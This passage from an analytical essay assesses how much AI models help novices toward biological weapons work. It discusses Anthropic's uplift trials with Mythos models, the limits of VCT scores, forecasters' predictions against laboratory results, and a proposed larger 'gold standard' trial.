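Two months later, the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 described a test in which Anthropic asked six teams to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Each team paired a PhD biologist with someone skilled in using language models, and had 16 hours and access to Mythos 5. Three of the biologists were plant disease specialists and three were general microbiologists. Independent experts ranked two of the three generalist teams above all the specialist teams for both scientific quality and feasibility. They also estimated that the plans would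 have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

Anthropic takes this as a sign that access to the model cancelled out the specialists' advantage. It may have, but six teams are too few to show it. If all the teams were equally good, generalists would take the top two places 20% of the time by chance. There were also no teams without AI, so nobody knows whether the specialists would have won without it. Still, the trial makes it harder to assume that specialists would always get more out of the same model.

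In another trial with Mythos 5, five teams of three worked on catastrophic scenarios. Each team had a PhD biologist, a person with operational experience and a heavy user of language models. The teams reported moderate to high uplift on most parts of the work, but every plan again had critical gaps.

VCT scores could not have predicted the difference between these two rounds of trials. Mythos 5 scored 56%, slightly below Mythos Preview. Yet Anthropic considers Mythos 5 more capable and said its decision about the higher risk threshold was much less clear than before. Once models score far above the expert baseline, trials with people may reveal changes that the test scores do not.

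Such trials would need to be larger and more independent to be relied on that heavily. Anthropic designed these trials itself and used them to decide how to release its own products. Anthropic again concluded, with some uncertainty, that a later model, Mythos 5.1, could help with known weapons but could not replace the rare experts needed for new ones. An outside assessment, MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, recommends that the company run larger trials with people and commission independent risk assessments.

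### What forecasters expected from the laboratory trial

Before Active Site published its results, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them. The table gives the median forecast for the share of novices who would complete all three core tasks.

| Forecasters | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
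| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists did worst, though the size of the gap is uncertain because there were only 17 of them. Their main mistake was overestimating how well beginners would do without AI. They expected almost a third to succeed with only the internet, perhaps because people who have done a task for years forget how hard it was to learn. They thought AI would raise the success rate by about a third, while the superforecasters expected it to double. The experts whose scores set the baseline may therefore be poor judges of what a beginner can do with expert-level advice.

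Most forecasters underestimated AI in the earlier study by Williams, Righetti and colleagues, where it matched the best team of virologists on the VCT years before they expected. In this study, most overestimated how much AI would help novices in the laboratory. Both mistakes would make sense if forecasters assumed that test scores and practical help rise together.

The institute also asked about the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, whether deliberate or accidental, that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion in damage. The median forecast was 0.3% before the results and 0.2% after them. Of the 65 people who answered again, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 made no change and nine raised theirs, although the institute writes that most forecasters lowered their estimates slightly. Estimates varied far more between forecasters than between the two surveys. In the first survey,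 the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

These figures are much lower than the 1.5% that the median expert in the earlier study gave for a scenario in which AI matched the best team on the VCT. AI had already done so by the time the institute ran the new survey.

| Condition | Earlier study, median expert | New survey, median of all forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 0.3%, then 0.2% |
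| AI matches the best of five teams on the VCT | 1.5% | Already true |
| Half of novices succeed | 1.25%, if they can make influenza virus | 1.3%, if they complete the core tasks |

The drop from 1.5% to 0.3% doesn't measure how much anyone changed their mind, because the two groups of forecasters included different people and the questions weren't identical. The new survey also counted outbreaks that do great economic damage but kill fewer people, which should have made its estimates higher. But superforecasters made up almost two-fifths of the new group, and the superforecasters in the earlier study had given only 0.7% for the VCT condition.

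But both groups put the risk at about 1.3% if half of novices can make influenza virus. The experts in the earlier study thus treated a top VCT score as at least as alarming as that outcome. In the Active Site trial, people had access to a model with that VCT score, and 5.2% completed the core tasks. This is a good reason to think 1.5% was too high for what o3 could do, although models have improved since then.

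After seeing the results, the forecasters expected 7% of novices with AI to succeed in a repeat of the trial in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Those are modest increases given how much AI may improve over that time. If a new trial found that AI raised the success rate from 5% to 25%, the median forecaster would put the outbreak risk at 0.7%.

### A more demanding trial

One proposal for a "gold standard" trial, which predates all of these studies, would come closer to the situation people worry about. Participants without expertise would each get $50,000, a secure laboratory equipped like a garage lab, and perhaps three months to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish. Half would have AI and half would have only the internet. They would have to find a method, buy the equipment, deal with suppliers' customer checks and learn the practical skills by themselves. Anyone who succeeded would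 receive a large payment. Experts could supervise for safety, and a trusted team could handle any step too dangerous for the participants.

The Active Site trial followed part of this plan. It had random assignment, real laboratory work and more participants than any earlier study, but it supplied the equipment and materials and kept the tasks separate. A gold-standard trial would test whether people can carry out the whole process themselves. Adding a third group of working virologists with only the internet could also show whether novices with AI match experts in practice.

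People would still argue about what the result meant. The proposal itself raises the questions of who counts as a non-expert, which virus to choose, and whether a 5% success rate would justify drastic action or whether it would take 50%. Even a 5% rate can mean many successes if many people try.

One reader objected that complete beginners are the wrong people to test. The need for basic skills, such as measuring small amounts of liquid, offers little protection, because many people have spent a month or more in a laboratory and could teach someone else. The reader wanted separate tests for people with different amounts of experience. A trial with biology students might find more uplift than one with beginners, since students could follow the AI's advice and notice some of its mistakes but would still lack an expert's knowledge.

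Another problem arises if both groups do well. The trial would then show little uplift, and a company could fairly say that its AI had made little difference. But the trial would also show that people without expertise can make a virus using only the internet, which is worse news than if only the group with AI had done well. Safeguards on AI models would do little about that risk, so governments would have to rely more on other measures, such as checks on who can buy synthetic DNA.
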